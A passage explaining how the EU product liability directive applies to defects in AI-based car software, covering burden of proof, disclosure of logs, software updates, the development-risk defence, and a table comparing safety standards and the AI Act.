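In the crash with two faults, a victim would not have to show whether the distance program or the neural network caused the crash, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole car, including the components it installed. This is fair to the victim, who cannot examine either part, but it means the court can decide the case without anyone finding the defect.

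Manufacturers have to disclose only evidence they have, and the directive does not require them to record anything. A company that kept no log can't be penalised for withholding one, but it may struggle to rebut a presumption. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep takeover records and proofs, which could show that the car behaved correctly.

Under the directive, a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company can correct its software without admitting fault. But the company cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect came from an update under its control, or that it never supplied an update needed for safety.

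| Rule | Explanation | Log | Proof | Control over changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | no | records of changes | recommended at higher levels | yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | no requirements | no requirements | no requirements | no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | not in general | monitoring in use | safety argument, not necessarily a proof | yes |
| EASA concept paper | yes | yes | evidence from training and checks | yes |
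| AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | enough to interpret outputs | yes | no | new assessment after substantial changes |
| Product liability directive | understandable evidence, if a court orders it | only disclosure of existing ones | no | liability for updates |

Manufacturers are still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company might argue that this is true of any fault in a neural network's weights. The argument is weak for a small cruise controller, which a program can now check in half a second, but stronger for a network that drives from camera images.
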